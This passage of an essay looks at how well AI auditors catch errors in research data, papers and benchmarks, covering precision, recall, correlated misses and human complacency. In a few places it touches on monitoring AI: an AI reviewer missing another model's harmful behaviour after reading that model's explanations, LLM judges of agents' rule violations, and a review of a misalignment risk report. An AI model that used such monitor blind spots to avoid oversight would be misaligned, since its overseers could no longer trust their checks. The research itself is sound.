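| 10 | 0.1% | about 10 | about 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 5% | 99 | 45 | 69% |

If this auditor found all ten errors every time, its precision would rise only from 16.7 to 16.8 percent. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would triple its precision.

Whether 17 percent is good enough depends on how long it takes to establish whether a flagged error is real. At one minute per flag, the archive's staff could check all 59 flags in an hour and remove ten errors. At four hours per flag, they would need about 240 hours. If they could check a column themselves in ten minutes, checking all 1,000 would take only 167 hours, and they would be better off without the auditor. With 59 flags for 1,000 columns, the auditor saves time as long as checking a flag takes less than about 17 times as long as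 checking a column from scratch.

### 872 major errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced that his project had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. By his account, the project indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and did "progressively more thorough checks on thousands more". He also said that other papers had cited the errors many times and that most were still uncorrected.

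*In defense of astrophysics*, by the computer scientist Greg Durrett (2026), gives a much lower figure for the number of papers that the project examined closely. According to the website, a screening of 50,269 papers for signs such as copied text, leftover chatbot phrases, retractions and forgotten "TODO" notes found very little wrong. Claude then checked the 200 most-cited papers in detail, and another 459 in a later pass. The 872 errors come from those 659 papers.

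In 50,000 papers, 872 major errors would be about one for every 58 papers, but in 659 papers they are 1.3 per paper. Refine's check of 100 papers from top economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. Either major errors are far more common in influential astrophysics papers than in those economics papers, or many of the 872 are not major errors.

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to review a few findings on papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about why heavier galaxies contain a larger share of elements such as oxygen. Astronomers estimate that share from a galaxy's light with a formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers for the same light. Claude objected that the paper's simulations matched the observed history of galaxies only because the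 comparison used different calibrations for different eras.

Torrey thought the paper's claim that the simulations matched the observations was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. He found the audit's proposed correction barely readable and objected that it relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he helped write one of the papers that criticise its claim.

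Durrett's post also discusses the fourth finding, about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating exploding stars. An explosion pushes gas outwards in all directions, and the pushes should cancel, leaving the total momentum unchanged. The simulation divides the explosion's momentum among neighbouring parcels of gas and boosts it to allow for effects too small to simulate. Claude objected that giving each parcel its own boost breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims. For example, pushes of +10 and −10 on two parcels cancel, but if the simulation multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4, they become +30 and −40, which add up to −10.

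The two findings need different kinds of checking. Anyone who can run the simulation code can check the second by adding up the momentum before and after an explosion, although a specialist may still have to say whether the paper promised exact conservation at that step and whether the imbalance is big enough to affect a galaxy. The first finding depends on how well a simulation has to fit before a paper may call it a match, which a calculation of that sort wouldn't settle.

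Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the AI's own, and that so far the project has made people spend time correcting the AI rather than the reverse. A few findings are not enough to establish the first claim, particularly since Torrey chose papers he knew rather than drawing them at random. Checking a random sample of 100 findings would give the audit's precision to within about 10 percentage points. But if each finding takes a specialist an hour, the sample would take 100 hours, and the whole list would take 872, or about 22 working weeks. Handmer does not appear to have published a reply.

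### How often the flags turn out to be right

In late 2025, the developers of a checker based on GPT-5 reported running it on papers from three leading AI venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. It looked only for objective mistakes and flagged at least one in 99.2 percent of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, according to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a Chinese news article about AI checks of published research. The original study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), also measured the checker's precision. Experts reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent.

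At 83 percent precision, about 3.9 of the 4.7 flags on an average paper are real, so the headline is probably close to the truth. Precision is high partly because small mistakes are so common in these papers. But a flag that almost every paper receives can't help an editor decide which papers to examine. Mistakes that might affect how readers interpret the results are more useful for that, and far fewer papers had at least one (30.8 percent at NeurIPS and 23.8 percent at ICLR). More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics and formulas, so the 83 percent figure doesn't measure precision on data errors.

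A good average also doesn't guarantee good precision on the flags that matter most. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow the rules set for them, used a language model to judge violations. Two people independently labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. They found 42 violations in the other 207. The model caught 38 of these but also flagged 121 cases that were fine, giving it 90 percent recall and 24 percent precision. On one rule classed as critical, every violation it reported was a false alarm.

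For policy research, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had a human expert, Bente Presse, judge the findings. An answer key isn't enough to measure precision, because real errors that nobody planted would count as false alarms. Presse judged findings from Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott selected it. A later model, Codex 5.6 Sol, achieved the 99 percent recall. CRED therefore doesn't show whether Codex 5.6 Sol also raises few false alarms.

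Two smaller checks found few false alarms. The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers in his areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. *One note in three* (2026) audited AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations, and gave a physician 21 of the audit's findings mixed with nine decoys. The physician, who did not know which were which, rejected one of the 21.

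| What the AI checked | Flags judged | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 316 | 263 | 83% |
| Agents' compliance with rules | 159 | 38 | 24% |
| Mathematics papers | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| AI-written medical notes | 21 | 20 | 95% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. An auditor whose flags are right only 55 percent of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 tries. The physician also endorsed serious errors that the audit had considered and rejected. Those may have been real errors that the audit was too strict to report, or the physician may tend to accept most reported errors, which would make any auditor look precise.

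Experts can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level knowledge on claims from AI-written research reports and found that, without help, they were right only 60.8 percent of the time. If such a specialist judged an auditor's flags, and was equally accurate on real errors and false alarms, an auditor whose flags were all correct would appear to have 61 percent precision, and one whose flags were all false alarms would appear to have 39 percent. Measured precision therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, which is another reason to prefer flags that anyone can confirm or reject.

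Testers can also measure false alarms directly by mixing planted errors with unaltered material. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that writes and checks papers, did this with 11 planted errors and 25 untouched citations and claims in each of three rounds. The design is right, but a small test can't measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. Even an auditor that flagged none of the 75 untouched items could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. In the archive with ten bad columns, a 4 percent rate would mean 20 percent precision, while a 0.1 percent rate would mean 91 percent.

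### What makes a flag cheap to settle

Anyone can dismiss some false alarms in seconds by looking at the flagged sentence or the cited source. In real runs of *ScientistCrew*, one check misclassified a sentence saying that a result was not significant as a claim that it was. Another failed to find genuine quotations in their sources because the text extracted from the PDFs contained hyphens from line breaks.

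Many flags about data errors are nearly as quick to check. If an auditor reports that a join turned 3,000 births into 6,000 rows, a reader can count the rows. If it reports that the asylum study matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with a weather station in Texas, the reader can compare the two sets of coordinates. Another example comes from a company's audit of papers at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The version its authors released had trained 6.31 percent, about eight times as many. Counting the trained parameters takes one short command, though only the authors can say whether the paper is wrong or they uploaded the wrong file.

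These flags take little work to check because the study, or its data documentation, usually supplies a written standard to compare the numbers with. Pounds and kilograms also have an agreed conversion, whereas Torrey objected to the first astrophysics finding partly on the grounds that no single calibration deserves that much trust. Checking a claim that a comparison is misleading requires someone who knows what the field considers fair, and two such people may disagree.

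Data errors are a favourable case for AI auditors because flags can be quick to check. An auditor with 17 percent precision is worth having if a research assistant can check each flag in a minute, but even one with 80 percent precision may not be if each flag takes a professor an afternoon.

The advantage shrinks when the files don't contain the answer. Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, noticed that an AI's predicted boiling point clashed with a 75-year-old database. According to 程, he assumed his model was at fault and checked it first. He found that the database was wrong only after tracing the figure back through the original literature by hand. The flag concerned a single number, but he couldn't have resolved it by looking at the database alone. Checking the high fish consumption recorded for landlocked Uganda similarly requires finding out how much fish Ugandans eat.

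After confirming an error, a reader still has to find out whether it matters. They can see in a minute that an analysis has lost its cases from 2001, but they have to rerun the regression to learn whether the result changes. For a large study with slow code, rerunning the regression can take longer than confirming the error.

### Flags that come with a test

One remedy is to shift more of this work to the auditor by requiring each flag to come with either a short program that demonstrates the error or a corrected estimate that shows its effect. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, the optimisation researcher Madeleine Udell (2026) calls a paper reproducible if its evidence "can be inspected and rebuilt", and this requirement would apply the same standard to the auditor's flags.

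In the study of babies, the auditor would have to support a flag that some weights "may be in pounds" by quoting the line in the documentation about one hospital's scales. It would also have to supply a script that prints the average weight at each hospital and fails if one is about 2.2 times the others. It would then convert that hospital's weights, rerun the regression and put the new estimate beside the published one. Other software could run the script first and discard any flag whose script didn't confirm the auditor's claim. An editor could sort the remaining flags by how much they change the result and check the largest changes first.

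Mathematicians already have something like this in the counterexample. If a theorem covers every object of some kind, a single exception refutes it, and checking that exception is often much easier than following the proof. But even a correct flag that comes with proof may not be worth much of anyone's time. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports the results of a search for counterexamples in recent papers. Among 656 papers posted before August 2026, 64 percent had at least one. Only 6 percent had one that forced a central claim to be reworked, and in 28 percent the author's meaning was clear and only the literal wording failed.

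The auditor may also write a test that rests on a wrong assumption. For example, a script might flag any landlocked country that eats more than 15 kilograms of fish per person. The script would run without errors, but a flag on Uganda would not show that the figure is wrong, because Uganda has large lake fisheries. A reader therefore has to check the assumption behind the test, so the quotation from the documentation matters as much as the code.

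Corrected estimates carry a similar risk. *To Err Is Human* found that the GPT-5 checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified, leaving about a quarter without one. A corrected estimate can also hide a separate choice. Heyes and Saberian, for example, fixed the court and time errors in their data but left out Chinese applicants in the same revision. An auditor should make one change at a time so that readers can see how each one affects the result.

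Writing and running all these tests takes more computing, but the time it saves specialists may justify that. OpenAI tested an AI code reviewer and found that, even with a small computing budget, it caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already found. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only known bugs, so it couldn't show whether new findings were correct unless a person checked them.

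Requiring a corrected estimate for every flag would rule out some of the best flags. An auditor with only the asylum study's posted files could not have produced a corrected estimate for the withdrawn applications, but it could have compared the number of cases with the official total. A reader could have checked that comparison in a few minutes.

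## What a clean report is worth

When an auditor reports an error, someone can check it, but a clean report gives the reader nothing to check. Its value depends on how often the auditor gives clean reports to studies that contain an error and how often it gives them to studies that don't.

### The risk that remains

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 studies and 250 of them contain an error, about the same share as had coding errors in the mass reproduction. If the auditor has 83 percent recall, the best CRED score in February 2026, about 43 of the 250 faulty studies get a clean report. Suppose 90 percent of the 750 sound studies, or 675, also get one. Then about 43 of the 718 clean reports are wrong, so a study with a clean report has about a 6 percent chance of containing an error, down from 25 percent before the audit.

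The same calculation works for any auditor. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the study contains an error. Let *r* be the auditor's recall and *s* the chance that a sound study gets a clean report. Then:

P(error | clean) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s]

The numerator is the share of all studies that are faulty and get a clean report, and the denominator is the share of all studies that get a clean report, faulty or not. The table below gives the remaining risk when *s* is 0.9. That value and the starting risks are assumptions.

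| Risk before the audit | Recall 50% | Recall 83% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 15.6% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 35.7% | 15.9% | 1.1% |

A study's starting risk of error matters as much as the auditor's quality. A clean report from a poor auditor on a study with a 5 percent risk leaves a lower risk of error than one from a much better auditor on a study with a 25 percent risk. False alarms matter less. At a 25 percent starting risk, if the auditor with 83 percent recall flagged half of the sound studies instead of a tenth, a clean report would leave a risk of 10.2 percent instead of 5.9 percent.

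The formula also measures false reassurance. If an auditor has 50 percent recall but someone believes it has 99 percent, they will put the remaining risk at 0.4 percent. The actual risk is 15.6 percent, more than 40 times as high. This mistake is easy to make because recall on natural errors has so far been much lower than CRED's 99 percent.

### Recall for the error a reader fears

An auditor can find most errors of one kind and almost none of another. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five language models, most of them small, on 150 code changes that contained known bugs. All five found about 70 percent of the security flaws. Four found none of the bugs that make a program slow, such as fetching database records one at a time, and the fifth found fewer than 5 percent. To recognise that kind of bug, a reviewer has to know how much data the program will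 handle, which the changed lines don't show.

The models also did far worse on real bugs than on planted ones. The best model's F1, the score that combines precision and recall, was 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real ones. Part of that drop comes from the test, because a program compiled the list of real bugs and may have included harmless edits. The real changes were also about 20 times as long as the planted ones, and scores fell steeply as length increased. Recall measured on a few lines of code is therefore a poor guide to recall on a replication package with thousands of lines.

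However good the model is, its recall is close to zero for errors that leave no trace in the files. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 studies contain an error visible in the files, and another 50 contain one that leaves no trace, like the midwife's 5.7. An auditor with 99 percent recall on visible errors misses two of the 200. It can't tell the other 50 from sound studies, so it gives nine in ten of them a clean report, as it does with sound studies.

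| | Studies | Clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Error visible in the files | 200 | 2 |
| Error that leaves no trace | 50 | 45 |
| Sound | 750 | 675 |

Of the 722 clean reports, 47 (6.5 percent) are wrong. A reader who put 99 percent into the formula would have expected 0.4 percent. A better model would also have missed nearly all of these errors. The risk of an untraceable error rose slightly, from 5 percent to 6.2 percent, because the audit removed most of the other faulty studies from the pool.

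A careful AI auditor could have fixed every error visible in the asylum study's posted files and still given a clean report to an analysis that counted withdrawn applications as denials. Access to the immigration agency's case records would have improved its chances of catching that error more than switching to a better model.

### When a second auditor helps

A second audit helps less when both auditors tend to miss the same errors. If each auditor misses 40 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, the two audits together will miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). But if the second auditor misses 80 percent of the errors that the first one missed, the two audits together will miss 32 percent (0.4 × 0.8).

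This overlap largely determines what a second clean report adds. If a study starts with a 25 percent risk, a clean report from the first auditor lowers it to about 13 percent. A second clean report lowers it to about 6 percent if the misses are independent, but only to about 11 percent if they overlap as much as in this example.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how often two models miss the same errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. In a fresh session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. GPT-5.4 missed 69 percent of the errors that Claude had missed (65 of 94), compared with 57 percent of all 150. Errors that were hard for one model were somewhat harder for the other as well.

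Adding another review by Claude raised the number of errors caught from 56 to 64, while adding one by GPT-5.4 raised it to 85. Some of the larger gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not just a different one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. Claude did significantly worse when asked to look again in the same conversation than when it started a fresh session. These counts are approximate because a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number and keyword.

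Song's numbers also show that the overlap between two auditors' findings can be a poor guide to how many errors remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for errors if the auditors are independent. One auditor found 56 errors, the other found 64, and 35 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. Together they found 85 different errors, which suggests that about 17 remained, but the actual number was 65. The estimate was too low because both auditors had caught the easy errors, which increased the overlap.

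Other tests, mostly outside auditing, have measured whether models give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. If the pattern holds for today's models, two of the best auditors may share more mistakes than two mediocre ones. However, all the models in that comparison are now old, and a misleading question can lead two otherwise unrelated models to the same wrong answer.

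A larger panel runs into the same limit. Statisticians express it as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the source of the nine-judge result cited in the swarm study, found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. Auditors pool their findings instead of voting, so a more relevant result is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

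Choosing models from different families only partly reduces the errors they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Ten judges were still worth only about 3.5 independent ones.

Different models can fail in the same place because of the task itself. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran 48 versions on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification. Human programmers had also shared mistakes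 in the 1986 experiment that this one copied. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

For auditors, the study's documentation is the counterpart of that specification. If the README (the file that introduces a replication package) wrongly gives kilograms as the unit for all weights, every auditor that believes it will make the same mistake. Anthropic found in 2026 that an AI reviewer could miss another model's harmful behaviour when it also read that model's explanations. An auditor should therefore treat a README or a code comment as a claim to test. A comment such as "convert pounds to kilograms" records what the programmer intended, and the auditor can check whether the conversion happened by looking at the average weight at each hospital.

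A good compromise is to let one auditor work from the data before it reads the authors' explanations, then compare its findings with those of an auditor that read everything. This is better than hiding the documentation from auditors entirely, since it may be the only place that gives the units. Song tested a similar restriction by withholding the original request from some reviewers. Scores rose by two or three points for the two weaker models and hardly changed for GPT-5.4, but none of these differences is strong evidence of an effect.

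A person may be a better second auditor than another model, because people's mistakes are less like a model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. But a person adds an independent check only if they examine the data themselves.

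### Whether people still check

A clean report can make a human reader less likely to find an error. Suppose an AI auditor misses 40 percent of errors and a person working independently would miss 75 percent. Together they would miss 30 percent. If the person skims because the report is clean, and so misses 95 percent, the pair will miss 38 percent, which is hardly better than the 40 percent the AI misses alone.

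In experiments on medical images, this effect can be large, but it doesn't always appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
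|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the experts lost almost half their accuracy. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well a real product works. A specific wrong rating may also sway people more than a report that lists no errors.

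*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found the reverse. In double reading, a second person reviews each mammogram after a first reading. Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague, and their odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0 percent) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The results may differ because these readers were clearly responsible for giving a second opinion, whereas the radiologists in the other study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which is closer to the situation of an editor whose audit agent has been right all year.

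An AI check can also change where people look. In a controlled study described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert programmers given AI-written code reviews found more minor problems than those without the reviews, but no additional severe ones, and they saved no time. There were signs of a similar pattern in Brodeur's experiment with ChatGPT.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of this problem in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*. Two referees who read the same AI assessment can pick up the same blind spots, so a journal may learn more by giving it to only one of them. Holding the assessment back until both have submitted their reviews doesn't fully solve the problem, because referees who know that an AI will check the merges may decide in advance not to check them themselves. Gans suggests that journals test their policies by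 randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how much the referees disagree.

How an auditor presents its answer also affects whether people catch its mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about documents were correct. Those who also received a language model's explanation trusted the AI more and caught its errors less well than those who had only the document. Those who received selected supporting passages instead of an explanation relied on the AI less, sometimes too little. This favours an audit report that shows the row counts over one that explains why the merge is sound.

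People can miss misleading claims even when they have tools to check them. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave 22 people several tools for checking articles based on data, including an AI checker. The checker correctly labelled 12 of 29 misleading claims, and the participants, who made the final decisions, correctly labelled 15. Both marked most of the misleading claims they missed as verified. About 39 percent of the claims with a definite answer were misleading, compared with up to 28 percent of those the checker passed. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the checker made people less careful or the claims were hard to check.

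The more researchers use AI, the worse they may become at catching errors it misses. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an experiment in which 67 people judged news items over four weeks. A chatbot made them 21 percent more accurate while they were using it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without its help had fallen by 15 percentage points, although about a quarter of them felt they were improving. Researchers who stop examining data themselves might similarly lose the habit of questioning implausible values, such as unusually heavy babies at one hospital.

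None of these experiments gave people a clean audit of a dataset and measured how carefully they searched the data afterwards. An experimenter could test this by planting an error that the auditor is known to miss, giving half the readers the clean report, and comparing how many in each half find the error. Until someone does, we can only infer the risk of complacency in data checking by analogy. Complacency would be most worrying for errors that leave no trace in the files, because only a person might catch them.

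### What the report has to contain

A reader can't judge the remaining risk from the words "no serious errors found", because the auditor may have read every script and tested every merge, or read almost nothing. In *AI Reviews That Read Nothing*, software engineer Mikhalev (2026) describes an automated system that reviewed the packaged software he relied on. He found that for about a third of the packages, the AI would have written its next review with nothing to read.

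Human evaluators sometimes state such limits. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". They add that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but removed none. Readers therefore know that the reviewers could judge the company's reasoning but had not checked its underlying data.

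An audit agent's report needs four kinds of information to be equally useful. The entries here are invented for the study of babies.

| What to state | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | All nine scripts and the births table, but not the list of weather stations | A wrong station could have gone unnoticed |
| Tests run | Average weight by hospital; row counts before and after the join | Nobody tested the time zone |
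| Records not available | The hospitals' handwritten records | A typing error like the midwife's would pass |
| Known recall by error type | Mixed units: 47 of 50 planted errors found. Wrong time zone: not measured | A clean report is good evidence about units but not about time |

The list of files should come from the software that runs the agent's commands, not from the agent's memory, and it should show how much of each file the agent read. An agent that printed only the first 20 rows of a table has opened the file, but it may have missed a hospital whose records start at row 5,000.

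A report should give the result of each test as well as its name. "Checked the merge" could mean that the agent counted the rows or that it read the code and thought it looked right. "3,000 rows before the join, 3,000 after, no births without a match" is only slightly longer, and a reader can repeat the check. The reader can also see what the test could not have caught, such as births matched one-to-one with weather from the wrong Arlington.

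When records are missing, the report should name the errors they might have revealed. An auditor of the asylum study could have written that the posted data did not show how each case ended, so the auditor could not confirm that judges had decided all of them. Readers would then have known what to ask the authors, even if the auditor had found nothing wrong.

Recall by error type is the hardest item to supply, because someone has to measure it. An auditor's own confidence can't replace that measurement, because the auditors on CRED were poorly calibrated. The report should also give the number of errors in the test. An auditor that finds all 20 planted errors could still have a true recall as low as 86 percent. It would have to find about 300 without a miss to show that its recall exceeds 99 percent.

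An editor can get a more relevant figure by planting errors in copies of the study under audit. The editor could remove one hospital's conversion from pounds in one copy and shift the clock by five hours in another, then rerun the analysis so that the tables and text agree. Each copy would go to a fresh session of the same auditor. If the auditor misses the shifted clock, its clean report on the original is little evidence that the study has no time-zone errors. Catching a planted error is weaker evidence than missing one, because the original authors may have made a subtler mistake than the editor thought to plant.

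## Errors in the tests used to measure AI systems

AI researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are datasets made up of tasks, an answer key and code that scores each answer. Many claims about what a model can do, or how safely it behaves, rest on these scores. People who write benchmarks make the same mistakes as other researchers, such as dropping rows or pointing to the wrong file.

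### How a faulty key changes a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A strong model that answers all 100 correctly scores 90. A weaker model correctly answers 80 of the 90 questions that have correct keys. On the other ten, it answers five correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on five. It scores 85, which is also the number of questions it answered correctly. The errors in the key have reduced the strong model's lead from 15 points to 5.

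An undocumented filter causes a similar problem. Suppose a task asks for the average weight of four babies who weigh 3.4, 3.1, 3.4 and 1.7 kilograms, which is 2.9 kilograms. If the task author's program drops babies under 2 kilograms before averaging, the answer key will contain 3.3. The test will then mark a model wrong for following the instructions and give credit to one that leaves out the smallest baby by mistake.

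Scoring code can also reject a correct answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six physics benchmarks. One problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18, but the scoring program compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 questions that the model had apparently failed and attributed only four of these failures to the model.

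Scores rose sharply after the review, but not always for the same reason. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. However, the review cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, and the model answered slightly fewer correctly than before (an average of about 91 over four attempts, down from 95.5). The entire rise therefore comes from dropping questions, and is only as trustworthy as the decisions to drop them. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed-matter theory, is clearer because reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and left the scoring method unchanged. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

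### Robots that looked less safe when they succeeded

In a safety benchmark, an error like this can make the more capable system look more dangerous. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited VLA-Arena, a public ranking of AI models that control robots. The ranking penalizes models for unsafe events, such as an object falling.

In one group of tasks, the stored starting height of each object was about 7 centimetres too high, so the software treated an object resting in its proper place as having fallen. In another group, the software compared a teapot's orientation with one it had stored before rearranging the scene. It also read the four numbers that describe an orientation in the wrong order.

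Jiang exposed both problems by scoring a robot that never moved. The code recorded a fall in 87 percent of its checks on teapots and in all 1,950 checks on the objects with the wrong height.

Because the code charged for falls only when the robot completed its task, models that succeeded more often accumulated more false charges. Jiang then scored the same recordings of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with the faulty code and with a later version:

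| Average cost (lower counts as safer) | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Later code | 1.1 | 15.3 |

Jiang doesn't accept either order as a real safety ranking. But someone choosing the "safer" model would have picked one from the first row and the other from the second, even though the robots' behavior was the same in both. The published figures for 26 of the 30 entries in the ranking are consistent with the faulty code.

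### Comparing the instructions with the program

An auditor can find many of these errors by checking whether the parts of a benchmark are consistent with each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which does this for benchmarks where an AI agent must write and run code.

For each task, BenchGuard gives a language model the instructions, a reference program that produces the official answer, the scoring code and details of the software environment. The model determines what the instructions require, then checks line by line whether the reference program does it. It also checks whether the scoring code would accept every valid answer, and looks for choices that a competent agent couldn't have guessed. It then merges duplicates and reports each problem with a severity, a confidence score and the relevant lines of code. The process uses a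 single request to the model and a few fixed checks.

Tu and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark for biological data analysis. Two of the defects in those tasks resemble errors in published studies.

One task asks for the correlation between the length of protein-coding genes and their average activity. The reference program first filters the genes by total activity, a step the instructions don't mention. An agent that keeps every gene can get a different correlation and be marked wrong.

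Another task asks which genes differ in activity between patients and healthy controls. The reference program adjusts for sex, but the instructions don't ask for that. Suppose a gene's activity is 10 in men and 4 in women, whether or not they are ill. If the patients are three men and a woman and the controls are three women and a man, the average is 8.5 for patients and 5.5 for controls. That difference disappears after adjusting for sex. An agent could reasonably report either result, but only the adjusted one matches the answer key.

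Independent experts had already corrected both defects, along with 22 others. At least three of the five models that Tu and colleagues tested also found each of these two. On the full list of 24, the models did much better together than alone:

| Whose findings count | Issues matched exactly, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 |
| Any of the five models | 20 |
| Issues found by at least two models | 15 |
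| Issues found by at least three models | 11 |

Pooling works because the models found different issues, though they also missed some of the same ones. If their misses had been independent, only about one issue would have been left unfound. A majority vote loses this advantage and does worse than the best model alone. The pooled count also depends on what judges whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Tu and colleagues used a language model for this, and using two other models instead gave pooled totals of 19 and 17.

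### What people still had to settle

The five-model audit of all 50 tasks took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38, including $5.98 for Opus. Gemini 3.0 Flash cost $0.53 and matched 11 issues, only two fewer than Opus.

Reading the findings takes more effort than producing them. Opus reported 66 findings, about five for every issue it matched. The five models together reported 383, including duplicates, or about 19 for every issue.

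Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections. Most were generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for details that were unimportant or available elsewhere. Another 24, some of them duplicates, described serious contradictions in five tasks.

In one of the five, the reference program discards two samples, KL3 and WL3, but the instructions don't mention this. All five models flagged the omission, but the experts had left it unchanged. The program's author may have had a good reason to exclude those samples. A model can show that the samples disappear, but somebody who knows the experiment has to decide whether to document the exclusion or restore them. The two repairs can lead to different correct answers, so Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve any change.

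### Auditing 34,285 tasks

A month after BenchGuard, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, described Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses agents instead of a single request to a model. It works in three steps:

1. A collector agent receives a benchmark's name and web address. It downloads the data and code, then writes a script that lists where to find each task's instructions, answer and scoring code.
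2. An auditor agent opens those files for one task. Its guidelines ask whether most of five competent specialists, given only the instructions, would produce an answer that the scoring code accepts.
3. The auditor writes a record of each issue. This gives its type (instructions, environment or scoring), its severity, the files that contain the evidence, the likely effect and a suggested fix.

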